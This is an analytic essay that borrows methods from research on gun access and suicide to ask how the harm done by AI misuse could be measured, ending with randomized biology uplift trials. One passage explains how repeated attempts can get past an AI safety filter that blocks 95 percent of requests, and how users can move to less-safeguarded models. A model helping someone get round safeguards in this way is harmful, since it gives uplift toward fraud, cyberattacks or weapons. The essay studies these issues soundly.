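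Researchers can't usually observe s or p2. They see gun suicides fall by N × p1 and other suicides rise by N × s × p2. Dividing the rise by the fall gives the offset, the share of prevented gun deaths that reappear as deaths by other methods:

offset = (s × p2) ÷ p1.

An offset of 40 percent could mean that 40 percent of people switched to an equally dangerous method, or that 80 percent switched to a method half as dangerous. The offset is enough to count the lives a restriction saved. To predict what would happen somewhere with different substitutes, a researcher would need to know s and p2 separately.

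Percentages can make an offset look larger or smaller than it is. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* describes a meta-analysis of barriers at places where many people had died by suicide. Deaths at those places fell by 86 percent, and deaths by the same method at nearby places rose by 44 percent. The total for that method fell by 28 percent (13 to 40). If the two groups of places made up the whole total, the places with barriers had about 55 of every 100 deaths before the barriers were built. Deaths there fell by about 48 and deaths elsewhere rose by about 20, so the increase offset roughly 40 percent of the decrease. This calculation leaves out anyone who switched to a different method.

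### The Brady Act and the problem of small effects

The Brady Act of 1994 required background checks on handgun buyers. It changed the rules in 32 states, while 19 other jurisdictions already had equivalent laws. Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook made a difference-in-differences comparison, subtracting the change in suicide in the 19 jurisdictions from the change in the 32 states over the same years. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national recession.

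Among people aged 55 and over, gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 after the law (interval about 0.4 to 1.4), or about 6 percent. Total suicides in this age group fell by 0.54 per 100,000, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.27 to a rise of 0.19. These estimates imply that suicides by other methods rose by about 0.38 per 100,000, offsetting 41 percent of the fall in gun suicides. That is close to the two-fifths in the comparison of states with more and fewer guns. Among people aged 21 to 54, Ludwig and Cook found no significant change in either kind of suicide.

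The lack of a significant change in total suicide doesn't show that older people simply switched to other methods. The interval for total suicide includes both zero, the result if every prevented gun suicide became a suicide by another method, and 0.92, the result if none did. Ludwig and Cook's study can't distinguish between these, and its best estimate lies between them. The interval is wider for total suicide than for gun suicide because the total also includes the random variation in other suicides.

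The effect is also a smaller fraction of the total. If guns account for a share f of all suicides, and a law reduces gun suicide by a fraction c, then

fall in total suicide = f × c × (1 − offset).

Guns account for about 55 percent of American suicides. A 6 percent fall in gun suicides would therefore reduce total suicides by 3.3 percent if nobody switched methods, and by about 2 percent if a rise in suicides by other methods offset 41 percent of the fall. Two percent is nearly 1,000 deaths a year, but total suicides fell by 1 percent between 2023 and 2024, so a researcher could easily miss an effect of that size among ordinary yearly changes.

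Laws that affect few people are even harder to assess. Peter Cummings and colleagues studied early laws on safe gun storage. Among children under 15, they found a rate ratio of 0.81 for gun suicides (0.66 to 1.01) and 0.95 for all suicides (0.75 to 1.20). The interval for all suicides runs from a 25 percent fall to a 20 percent rise.

Restricting guns also has less effect on total suicides where people seldom use guns. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) summarised 20 systematic reviews. One of these covered six studies of gun restrictions and young people, mostly outside the United States. Gun suicide fell in five of the six, but overall suicide did not. The reviewers thought this might be because guns were a relatively uncommon method among young people in those countries.

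### The dispute over Australia and Canada

After a mass shooting in Tasmania in 1996, Australia's governments adopted the National Firearms Agreement, banned several types of gun, and bought back hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers still disagree about whether the agreement reduced suicide.

Simon Chapman and colleagues (2006) reported in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* that gun suicide, already falling, fell at least twice as fast after the reforms. In *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, Baker and McPhedran (2007) used data from before the reforms to forecast gun deaths without them. They doubted that reducing legal gun ownership lowers gun homicide or accidental deaths, but they also found significantly fewer gun suicides than forecast. In *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, Lee and Suardi (2008) instead looked for sudden changes of direction in the data. They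 found little evidence that the reforms affected gun suicide and no sign that people switched to other methods.

The most thorough critic is Caillin Langmann, an emergency physician at McMaster University. Langmann (2025), in *A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"*, objects that suicide by other methods also fell in Chapman's data, so some wider change may have reduced suicide by every method. Kivisto's study of laws on child access to guns had the same problem. The fall in other suicides is evidence against large-scale switching, which should have increased them, but it also makes it hard to attribute the drop in gun suicide to the gun law. Langmann also cites a 2018 reanalysis of Chapman's later work that found statistically significant "effects" at dates when no law had changed.

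Langmann considers a study by Stuart Gilmour and colleagues the soundest because it used a comparison to account for other influences. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) found no additional effect on gun suicide among women and an upward shift in the trend among men. But the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted Gilmour's team as thinking it likely that broader changes to Australian gun laws in 1991 had done more to reduce gun suicide, and the team recommended a wider range of controls for the United States. Their study is good evidence against crediting the 1996 agreement with reducing gun suicide, but much weaker evidence against gun restrictions in general.

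Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the dispute for RAND, an American research organisation, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They judged the strongest evidence consistent with the agreement having reduced gun suicide, but noted that deaths were already falling before it. This evidence does not establish that suicide fell overall. An early study by Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos, which the Council relied on, found no significant effect on total suicide.

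The critics have a stronger case in Canada, which tightened its gun laws in 1977, 1991 and 1995. Langmann lists 13 studies of suicide after these laws and finds switching in nine. A separate review in 2022 found 11 studies. Nine linked the laws to less gun suicide, but seven found switching, and the reviewers concluded that overall suicide had not changed. Langmann's own 2016 study, another difference-in-differences comparison, found no link between the laws and total suicide, but it did find signs of switching among women and among men over 45. Langmann is right that a reviewer who records only a decrease in gun suicide would report these laws as successes and overlook the more important outcome, total suicide.

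The count of nine overstates the evidence, though. The studies examine the same few laws in one country, so they are not independent tests. Langmann also rejects comparing average rates before and after a law, which was common in the early research, because it ignores trends already under way. At least three of the nine studies relied partly or wholly on such comparisons. If these comparisons can't show that a law worked, they can't show that people switched methods either. Rich and colleagues found that suicides by other methods rose after the 1977 law, while Carrington and Moyer found that they fell in Ontario.

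### Changes that reached almost everyone

Gun laws usually apply to new purchases and leave most existing guns where they are. Researchers can learn more from a change that affects a whole group at once, whether or not its members want it.

The Israeli army stopped many soldiers from taking their weapons home at weekends, and reforms of the Swiss army left fewer men with a service weapon at home. Suicide fell afterwards in the groups affected. Because the army decided whose access changed, these results avoid the problem in the California study of people who gave up their handguns, who were already at higher risk. But an army worried about suicide may improve its mental health care at the same time, and soldiers are mostly young men, who may be more or less likely than other people to switch to another method.

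The best-known examples of a fall in total suicide involve gas and pesticides rather than guns. Total suicide fell after Britain replaced coal gas with natural gas in people's homes and after Sri Lanka restricted pesticides, so any switching to other methods did not offset the reduction. Neither change depended on a suicidal person's cooperation, and neither left a large stock of the old product in private hands for decades, as a gun law does.

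Other countries that changed their household gas had mixed results. Steeg and colleagues rely on a review by Lim and colleagues, who could estimate the effect in 13 countries. Suicides involving gas fell in all of them. Suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Those rises may not all reflect switching, but they mean Britain's experience is not a safe guide to what a restriction will do elsewhere.

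The evidence on pesticides is more consistent. The better studies in a recent review found that bans reduced pesticide suicides by about 28 to 61 percent and total suicide by 7 to 45 percent. The 45 percent figure is probably too high to be the effect of a ban alone. Even a 61 percent reduction in pesticide suicides would lower total suicide by that much only if pesticides had accounted for about three-quarters of all suicides and nobody switched to another method. Bans also worked better than licensing, which leaves the product available to anyone with a permit.

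Summaries of this research can make restrictions look more effective than the evidence supports. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports little evidence of switching after restrictions on poisons, citing the 62 evaluations that Lim's team reviewed. In those evaluations, suicide by the targeted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, but total suicide fell by a median of only 0.09. The middle half of the results for total suicide ran from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65. Recessions and other national trends probably explain much of that spread, so the medians don't prove that people switched, but they show that the effect on total suicide is often uncertain even when the effect on one method is clear.

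### The Council's verdict twenty years later

The Council concluded that no gun policy had yet been shown to reduce overall suicide in any population. It had 14 comparisons of places with stricter and looser gun laws. Of the nine that examined gun suicide, eight found less of it under stricter laws. Of the 11 that examined overall suicide, five found less, five found no significant difference and one had mixed results. Many of the comparisons covered the same states in the same years. The Council also had four studies with a design like Ludwig and Cook's, and none found a significant reduction in overall suicide.

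RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies for the fifth and final edition of its review of American gun policy, up from 67 in the first. RAND grades the evidence for each effect as supportive (the highest grade), moderate, limited or inconclusive. The table takes one grade from the 2023 edition and the rest from the 2026 edition, as reported in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

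| Law | Evidence of less gun suicide | Evidence of less total suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Child access prevention | Supportive, for children and adolescents | Moderate, for ages 14 to 20 (2023) |
| Higher minimum age to buy a gun | Supportive, for young people | Limited, for young adults |
| Waiting period before purchase | Moderate | Limited |
| Extreme risk protection orders | Limited | Limited |

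(Extreme risk protection orders, or red-flag laws, let a court temporarily remove guns from someone judged dangerous to themselves or others.)

The Council's verdict is therefore slightly out of date. RAND now recognises some evidence that all four kinds of law reduce total suicide, but for three of them the evidence has the weakest grade above inconclusive. The evidence on the fourth, child access prevention laws, has a higher grade but calls for caution, because Kivisto's team found a fall in suicides by other methods, which may be a sign of bias.

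Steeg and colleagues are more guarded, describing the effects of gun restrictions as small and the evidence as poor. They rated five of the six reviews that covered guns as critically low in quality. A low rating often meant that the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they excluded, so it doesn't show that their conclusions are wrong. The Miller group's storage study, by contrast, cites research in which restrictions greatly reduced suicides by the restricted method without appreciably changing suicides by other methods. That fairly describes some of the studies, but not the Canadian ones or those of household gas in most countries.

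Careful studies of waiting periods can reach quite different results. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods reduced gun suicide by about 5 percent and total suicide by 2 percent, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. Guns account for 55 percent of suicides, so a 5 percent reduction in gun suicide would lower the total by 2.75 percent if nobody switched methods. The 2 percent reduction therefore implies that other methods replaced about a quarter of the prevented gun suicides, although rounding alone could make that share much smaller or nearly a half. Hadah reports a larger reduction in gun suicide, 12 percent or 0.92 per 100,000, and no evidence of switching. In a closely related paper, Compta and Hadah (2025) put the reduction at 0.5 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant.

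Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Closer to the border, people could still get a gun quickly in the neighboring state, much as someone refused by one AI system can try another. These people change where they get the gun but keep the same method, so p2 equals p1 for them. The restriction therefore saves only those who don't make the trip.

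Newer studies more often count other suicides as well. Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, compared counties in four states that passed red-flag laws between 2018 and 2020 with counties in eight states that had none. To isolate the effect, they chose states that passed no other gun law at the same time or in the following year. They estimated 675 fewer gun suicides and no measurable increase in other suicides. A 2026 study by Maple Goh and colleagues, summarised in Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*, linked a combination of three kinds of state law to a 25 percent lower rate of gun suicide. Because that figure covers only gun suicides, it doesn't measure how many lives the laws saved.

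Gun laws can have weak measured effects even if access to guns strongly affects suicide. RAND found that household gun ownership accounts for 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a 2024 study by RAND researchers, estimated that the effects of individual gun laws were generally small and very uncertain five or more years after they took effect. Confounding may inflate the first result, as it can in any comparison of states. But a law can also have little effect because it barely changes who can reach a gun. Steeg and colleagues suggest that restrictions may achieve less where guns are widespread, because a household may own several. If a law leaves one of them in the house, N in the formula is close to zero, and we can learn almost nothing from the study about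 how many people would have switched.

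## Checking which features of gun suicide AI misuse shares

Keeping a gun away from a suicidal person can save a life because the crisis is often brief, the attempt takes only a single act, and an attempt with a gun is far more likely to be fatal than the average attempt. Researchers can measure the effect because a gun is a durable object at a known address, the person who uses it is also the person who dies, and death records count almost every case. AI misuse may lack some of the features that make guns dangerous to their owners, in which case access matters less. It may also lack the features that make the effect of guns measurable, so access to AI could matter a great deal even if researchers couldn't show it.

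### Why these features matter

People are less likely to switch to another method of suicide when the crisis is brief. Morral and colleagues note that suicide attempts are often impulsive and that people who survive even a serious attempt rarely die by suicide later. A delay can therefore prevent a death instead of postponing it. A fraudster will still want money next week, so a delay does less to prevent fraud.

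When harm takes one act, a more effective means leads directly to more harm. Most AI misuse takes several steps, and AI may help with only some of them. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so the whole plan succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI makes one step certain, the plan's chance of success rises to about 6 percent. If AI raises every step to 90 percent, it rises to about 59 percent. We can't tell much about a system's effect on the whole plan from its performance on one step unless we know how hard the other steps are.

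A gun is much more lethal than its substitutes for almost anyone who uses one, but how much more an AI system helps with misuse than its substitutes do depends on the user. A novice may gain a lot and an expert very little, and both gain less from a particular system once a comparable one is available.

Guns are also easy to trace, at least in California. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders* explains that virtually all lawful transfers there, including gifts and loans, must go through a licensed dealer, who sends the details to the state. People who move to California with guns have 60 days to report or transfer them. There is no such register for AI accounts, and one person can open several or borrow a friend's. A downloaded open-weight model is as durable as a gun, but anyone can copy it, and nobody has to record who has it.

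In a suicide, the actor and the victim are the same person, so the death certificate identifies the person whose access to a gun researchers need to measure. A fraud victim may report a loss without knowing who caused it, let alone what software that person used.

### Four kinds of misuse compared

| | Planning time | Steps | Victims | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun suicide | Often short | One | The person who acts | Death records count nearly every case |
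| Fraud | Days to months | Several, repeated for each victim | One to many thousands | Many victims never report it |
| Abusive imagery | Can be minutes | Few | Often one person, sometimes many | Victims may not know that an image exists |
| Cyberattack | Often weeks or longer | Many | One organisation, or everyone who relies on it | Victims may notice late or never |
| Weapons help | Months or years | Many, some of them physical | Potentially thousands | People would notice an attack, but may miss the preparations |

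Fraud has little in common with gun suicide. The fraudster's motive lasts, the work is repetitive, and someone who loses one tool can carry on with another at a lower volume. AI may mainly help by letting one person approach more victims, in which case a study of whether each approach succeeds would miss most of the effect. Victims often can't tell whether a message or voice was synthetic, so a count of "AI frauds" is unreliable, and total fraud losses are easier to count.

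Abusive imagery is closest to gun suicide in that someone angry with a former partner can act on the impulse within minutes, so Miessler's argument for friction is stronger here than for the other three harms. But a person can also make such images deliberately and repeatedly, and the harm continues as other people share them. Complaints depend on how many victims find out and are willing to come forward, so they can rise after a publicity campaign even if the number of images hasn't changed.

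How much AI helps in a cyberattack depends heavily on the attacker, since a skilled group already has tools and experience, while a novice may be unable to start without help. Investigators can often reconstruct what an intruder did inside a network, but they can seldom tell from this whether a person or a model wrote the code. The number of known attacks also depends on how hard defenders look, and defenders with better AI may find intrusions they would once have missed.

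Help with biological or chemical weapons is the form of AI misuse least like gun suicide. An attacker has to stay committed through months of work, much of it with materials that no chatbot can supply, so someone who is refused one day will probably still intend the attack later. Attacks are also too rare for researchers to learn much from counting them, so they rely on tests instead. Suppose that attacks normally average one a decade and that AI access doubles the rate. A decade would still have a 14 percent chance of passing with no attacks. If access had no effect, a decade would have a 26 percent chance of two or more.

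### Harm to other people and the evidence on gun homicide

All four kinds of misuse harm someone other than the user, so the closest gun evidence is on homicide, which is also closer to Wroe's worry about arming everyone. The evidence on homicide is much less consistent than the evidence on suicide.

The National Research Council found that within the United States, suicide was more common where more people owned guns, but homicide was not. The pattern was reversed between countries, where gun ownership had a substantial association with homicide and little or no association with suicide. The committee attributed the international pattern to the United States, which had a middling suicide rate and a far higher homicide rate than other developed countries.

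Guns can't be the only reason for that high rate. According to the National Research Council's figures for the early 1990s, the United States had 9.93 homicides per 100,000 people a year, 7.07 of them with guns. The rate without guns, 2.86, was still higher than the total homicide rate in Canada (2.16), Australia (1.79) or England and Wales (0.55). Some other cause must make the United States more violent, and violence may lead people to buy guns. The council's committee called the international research "suggestive but not conclusive".

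Morral and colleagues report that most studies of American cities, counties and states have since found more homicide where there are more guns. In their own study of changes over time, higher ownership did not clearly precede a rise in gun homicide. Over eight years, the expected gap between the places with the most and fewest guns was 0.33 gun homicides per 100,000 (interval −0.20 to 0.78), compared with 1.93 gun suicides (1.64 to 2.36). High rates of gun homicide preceded small falls in ownership, which is evidence against the idea that whole communities arm themselves in response to killings.

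The difference in precision arises partly because the killer and the victim are different people. Death records describe the victim, and the killer is often unknown. The researchers therefore couldn't compare killers with others in their demographic group, as they had done for suicide. They could only divide each state into urban and rural areas, which left 1,302 observations instead of 10,416. Research on AI misuse has the same problem, and it is worse when the offender lives in another country.

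Studies of individuals link access to a gun with homicide, but they mostly measure the risk of being killed rather than of killing someone. Anglemyer and colleagues pooled studies of homicide victims and found an odds ratio of 2.00 for access to a gun (confidence interval 1.56 to 3.02, corrected from an originally published 1.94). Their odds ratio for suicide was 3.24. The association may be weaker for homicide, but the pooled results don't establish that because the two confidence intervals overlap.

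*Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022) followed 17.6 million adults who did not own handguns, 595,448 of whom began living with someone who did. Those who lived with handgun owners were killed at 2.33 times the rate of those who lived with non-owners (1.78 to 3.05). They were 7.16 times as likely to be shot dead at home by a spouse or partner, and 84 percent of the victims of such shootings were women. This is strong evidence of danger to people who live with a gun owner, although households with and without handguns may differ in other ways. The finding is a poor guide to fraud or cyberattacks, because their victims have usually never met the offender.

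The question about AI is whether access makes a person more likely to harm others. Kleck and Hogan (1999), in *National case-control study of homicide offending and gun ownership*, asked the same question about guns by comparing people in prison for homicide with the general population. They chose offenders because earlier research had looked at victims. One finding from that research was that people in homes with guns were 2.7 times as likely to be killed.

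The homicide evidence is weaker even though guns are much more lethal than other means of assault. The Council's figures for 1999 and 2000 imply that about 18 percent of people injured in gun assaults died, compared with about 0.4 percent of people injured in other assaults. Some of that gap exists because people who shoot someone are more likely to intend to kill. Even when one means is much more lethal than its substitutes, its effect may not be clear in population data, because victims, offenders and local violence also vary.

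Robbery may be a better guide to fraud than homicide is, because robbers and fraudsters are both usually after money. Handgun killings accounted for virtually all of the rise in American homicide between 1985 and 1993, while gun robberies accounted for only 24 percent of the rise in robbery between 1974 and 1991. The periods differ, and neither figure shows what offenders would have done without guns. Still, the robbery figure suggests that crime for profit can rise sharply even when the most feared tool accounts for only a minority of the increase.

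Evidence on homicide can get stronger. For example, RAND is now more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce both gun homicides and total homicides.

### Why accident prevention is a poor model

The committee thought that research on guns and suicide had adopted some bad practices from accident prevention. That field had great success with car crashes, where drivers and engineers both want to prevent injuries. A seat belt works because nobody is trying to get round it. *Firearms and Suicide* warns that a model built for accidents can mislead when people intend the harm, because their preferences, motives and constraints affect what they do next.

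Tests of AI safeguards can mislead in this way. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests in a test. A user who comes across a dangerous subject by accident and asks once will almost always be refused. A user who intends harm can keep asking, and if each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts probably aren't independent, and the company may close the account long before the twentieth. But we can't tell from the 95 percent figure alone how much harm the filter prevents.

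The Council said offenders could get round limits on the gun market by getting a different gun, or by getting one from a different place or at a different time. An AI user can also wait for a model with fewer safeguards, which is a poor option in a brief crisis but may suit someone planning an attack over many months.

### Chatbot users in crisis

In one kind of AI harm, the user is also the victim. People with suicidal thoughts talk to chatbots, and some have later died. This harm resembles gun suicide more than the other harms do, since the crisis may be short and deaths are recorded. But a gun is a means of suicide, while a chatbot might make someone more or less likely to attempt it.

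OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Another 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million by February. If the 0.15 percent share had not changed, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

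These figures show that the need is large, but without a comparison group they don't show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. At the American rate given by the Council, about 11 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a population of 800 million would have 88,000 suicides a year, or about 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT affected nobody. A 10 percent effect would mean 8,800 more or 8,800 fewer deaths a year, and the count of 1.2 million is compatible with either.

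The count could also rise without more people having suicidal thoughts, for example if people came to trust chatbots more and disclosed such thoughts more often. Reverse causation is also likely, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) notes that chatbots appeal to people in crisis because chatbots are anonymous and always available, while human services have barriers. It describes the causes of harmful incidents as unclear.

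Individual cases have the same limitation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and later died. Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them or no one. A case like this can reveal a serious flaw in how a system responds, but cases in which a chatbot helped prevent a death rarely leave a comparable record.

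Surveys can compare users with one another. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studied people with mental health concerns, 51.5 percent of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Participants reported whether a chatbot had ever encouraged harmful behaviour or discouraged them from talking to other people. The analysis adjusted for distress, active suicidal thoughts and several other factors, which deals with some of the confounding. But 85 percent of the participants used AI for emotional support at least sometimes, so the survey provides little evidence about what would have happened to them without it. It also relies on what people remember and choose to report.

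"Using a chatbot" also covers different kinds of exposure. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps, which act as a friend or partner, alongside general-purpose models. The companion apps averaged 15.1 warning signs per trial, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose models. An AI judge scored the trials using criteria that experts had reviewed. The study measured how the products behaved, not how many users came to harm, but a cohort study that grouped both kinds of product together could hide a difference between them.

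To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare rates of suicide or attempts among people in similar distress who have different access to chatbots. The Council similarly thought that proposed registers of violent deaths could support conclusions about causes only with a suitable comparison group.

### What AI has that guns lack

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see how the model is used and stop that use, which a gun maker can't do after a sale. In principle, the company also has a better record of exposure than any gun study, because it can log the time and content of every conversation. It usually doesn't know what the user did afterwards, so to measure harm it would need to link its records to deaths, police reports or fraud losses.

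Monitoring also works less well in practice than in principle. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a small team at OpenAI can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that a system meant to alert parents so they could help had failed.

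*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, by the security research institute IST, concludes that the risk of malicious use rises as access to a model becomes more open. IST based this on working-group meetings, interviews and a survey of laboratories and other institutions. The conclusion is plausible, since openness removes ways to stop a user, but it is expert judgement rather than a measurement of how much harm openness has caused.

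One AI user can also harm many people, whereas each suicide is a single death. Suppose that 990 fraudsters have one victim each and another ten have 500 each, for a total of 5,990 victims. A restriction that stops 900 of the small operators removes 90 percent of the fraudsters but prevents only 15 percent of the harm. Stopping the ten large operators would prevent 83 percent of it if they didn't move to another system, but the most active offenders may also be the most likely to switch. The formula for switching gives everyone equal weight, so applying it to AI would require weighting each person by the harm they would do.

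As Zuckerberg argues, defenders use the same tools as attackers. Gun owners also use guns for self-defence, but software defence can protect many more people. If a defender uses AI to find a flaw in a widely used program, one repair can protect everyone who installs it, including people who never use AI. But attackers can use the same system to find flaws, and many people install repairs late.

Gun researchers have not worked out how to measure defence. The National Research Council found that estimates of how often people use guns defensively differed by a factor of 20 or more, partly because researchers disagreed about what counted. It also reviewed studies of laws that let people carry concealed guns. Some found that the laws reduced violent crime, some that they increased it and others that they made little difference. Small changes to the statistical models could alter the results, and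 the committee drew no conclusion about whether the laws helped or harmed, although one member dissented on homicide. An attack prevented by repairing software in time is at least as hard to count as a robbery deterred by the chance that the victim is armed.

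## Measuring what AI access adds in randomized trials

Researchers can assign access to AI at random, which they can't do with household guns. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets access. The groups then differ only by chance in skill, motivation and every other trait, measured or not, and the confidence interval accounts for these chance differences. Nobody ends up in the AI group because of a plan they already had, so reverse causation can't explain the result either. The researchers also know who had access, without asking relatives or relying on a proxy.

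In most trials of AI misuse, one group gets an AI system and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups perform.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, they randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, which may be more than the public would get from them.

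From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They used low-risk materials to work on tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

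Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

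Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates by task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |
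| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

If success at one task had been unrelated to success at another, about 2 percent of the AI group and 1 percent of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual shares were higher in both groups, partly because one task was open only to people who had completed another, and probably also because the same able people succeeded repeatedly. The main result depends on nine people. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

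To use more of the data, Hong's team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be, because the people who reach a late step are the same people who passed the earlier ones.

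AI access came closest to showing a clear effect on the task of growing cells. Among all participants, 69 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended regularly, the difference was larger, at 80 percent compared with 62.5 percent (P = 0.025). But excluding people after random assignment can bias the comparison, since those who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. Also, when several tasks are tested, one P value below 0.05 is not very surprising even if AI made no difference.

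Some comparisons within the trial have the same weaknesses as the gun studies. Participants who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the trial did not assign how much they used it. People who were struggling may have asked it more questions, which would hide a benefit. Participants' opinions were no more reliable as evidence of whether AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

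### What the null result rules out

While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict its outcome, and reported the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Across all 77, the median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent.

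At the forecast rate of 27 percent, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not enable a quarter of novices to do this work in eight weeks. It also rules out the forecast difference of 15 percentage points between the groups, because the measured difference in completion rates was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval of very roughly −9 to 6. The trial is much weaker evidence about the ratio between the groups' completion rates. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is inside the trial's confidence interval for the ratio, so AI may still have doubled a small chance of success.

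The trial was too small to settle that because so few people finished. When planning it, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the internet group's actual rate, they would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Ludwig and Cook had a similar problem when estimating the Brady Act's effect on total suicide.

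Earlier laboratory trials had even less chance of finding an effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten novices, five in each group, and the difference in favour of AI was not statistically significant. With groups that small, AI would have to turn almost certain failure into almost certain success for the difference to be significant.

### Written tasks and expert users

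AI made a much larger difference when participants only had to write answers or code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

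This study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. It had only 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order instead of a random one. A few participants found some of the questions online in full. These faults are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference, and the kind of task better explains why the two studies' results differ. Someone can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a form, but in a laboratory they have to understand the answer, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

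The ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 are also hard to compare directly because the largest possible ratio depends on how often people succeed without AI. When 55 percent of people succeed at growing cells without AI, AI can multiply the success rate by at most about 1.8. On a written test where hardly anyone succeeds without AI, a ratio of 4 may mean only a modest number of additional correct answers.

People with scientific training may be a greater concern than novices. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its Claude Mythos Preview model includes two trials with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons. They wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work, and those with AI scored significantly higher than those with only the internet. But according to *CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of the card, expert graders found that no plan in the more dangerous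 scenario was both greatly improved by the model and one that someone could credibly carry out.

The other trial, on virology, compared successive models. Participants made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and none of them produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2* of the same summary. Mythos Preview appears to be an improvement, but participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was less useful for this task or the averages vary by about one error through chance. If the variation is chance, the drop from 5.6 to 4.3 is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview helped more.

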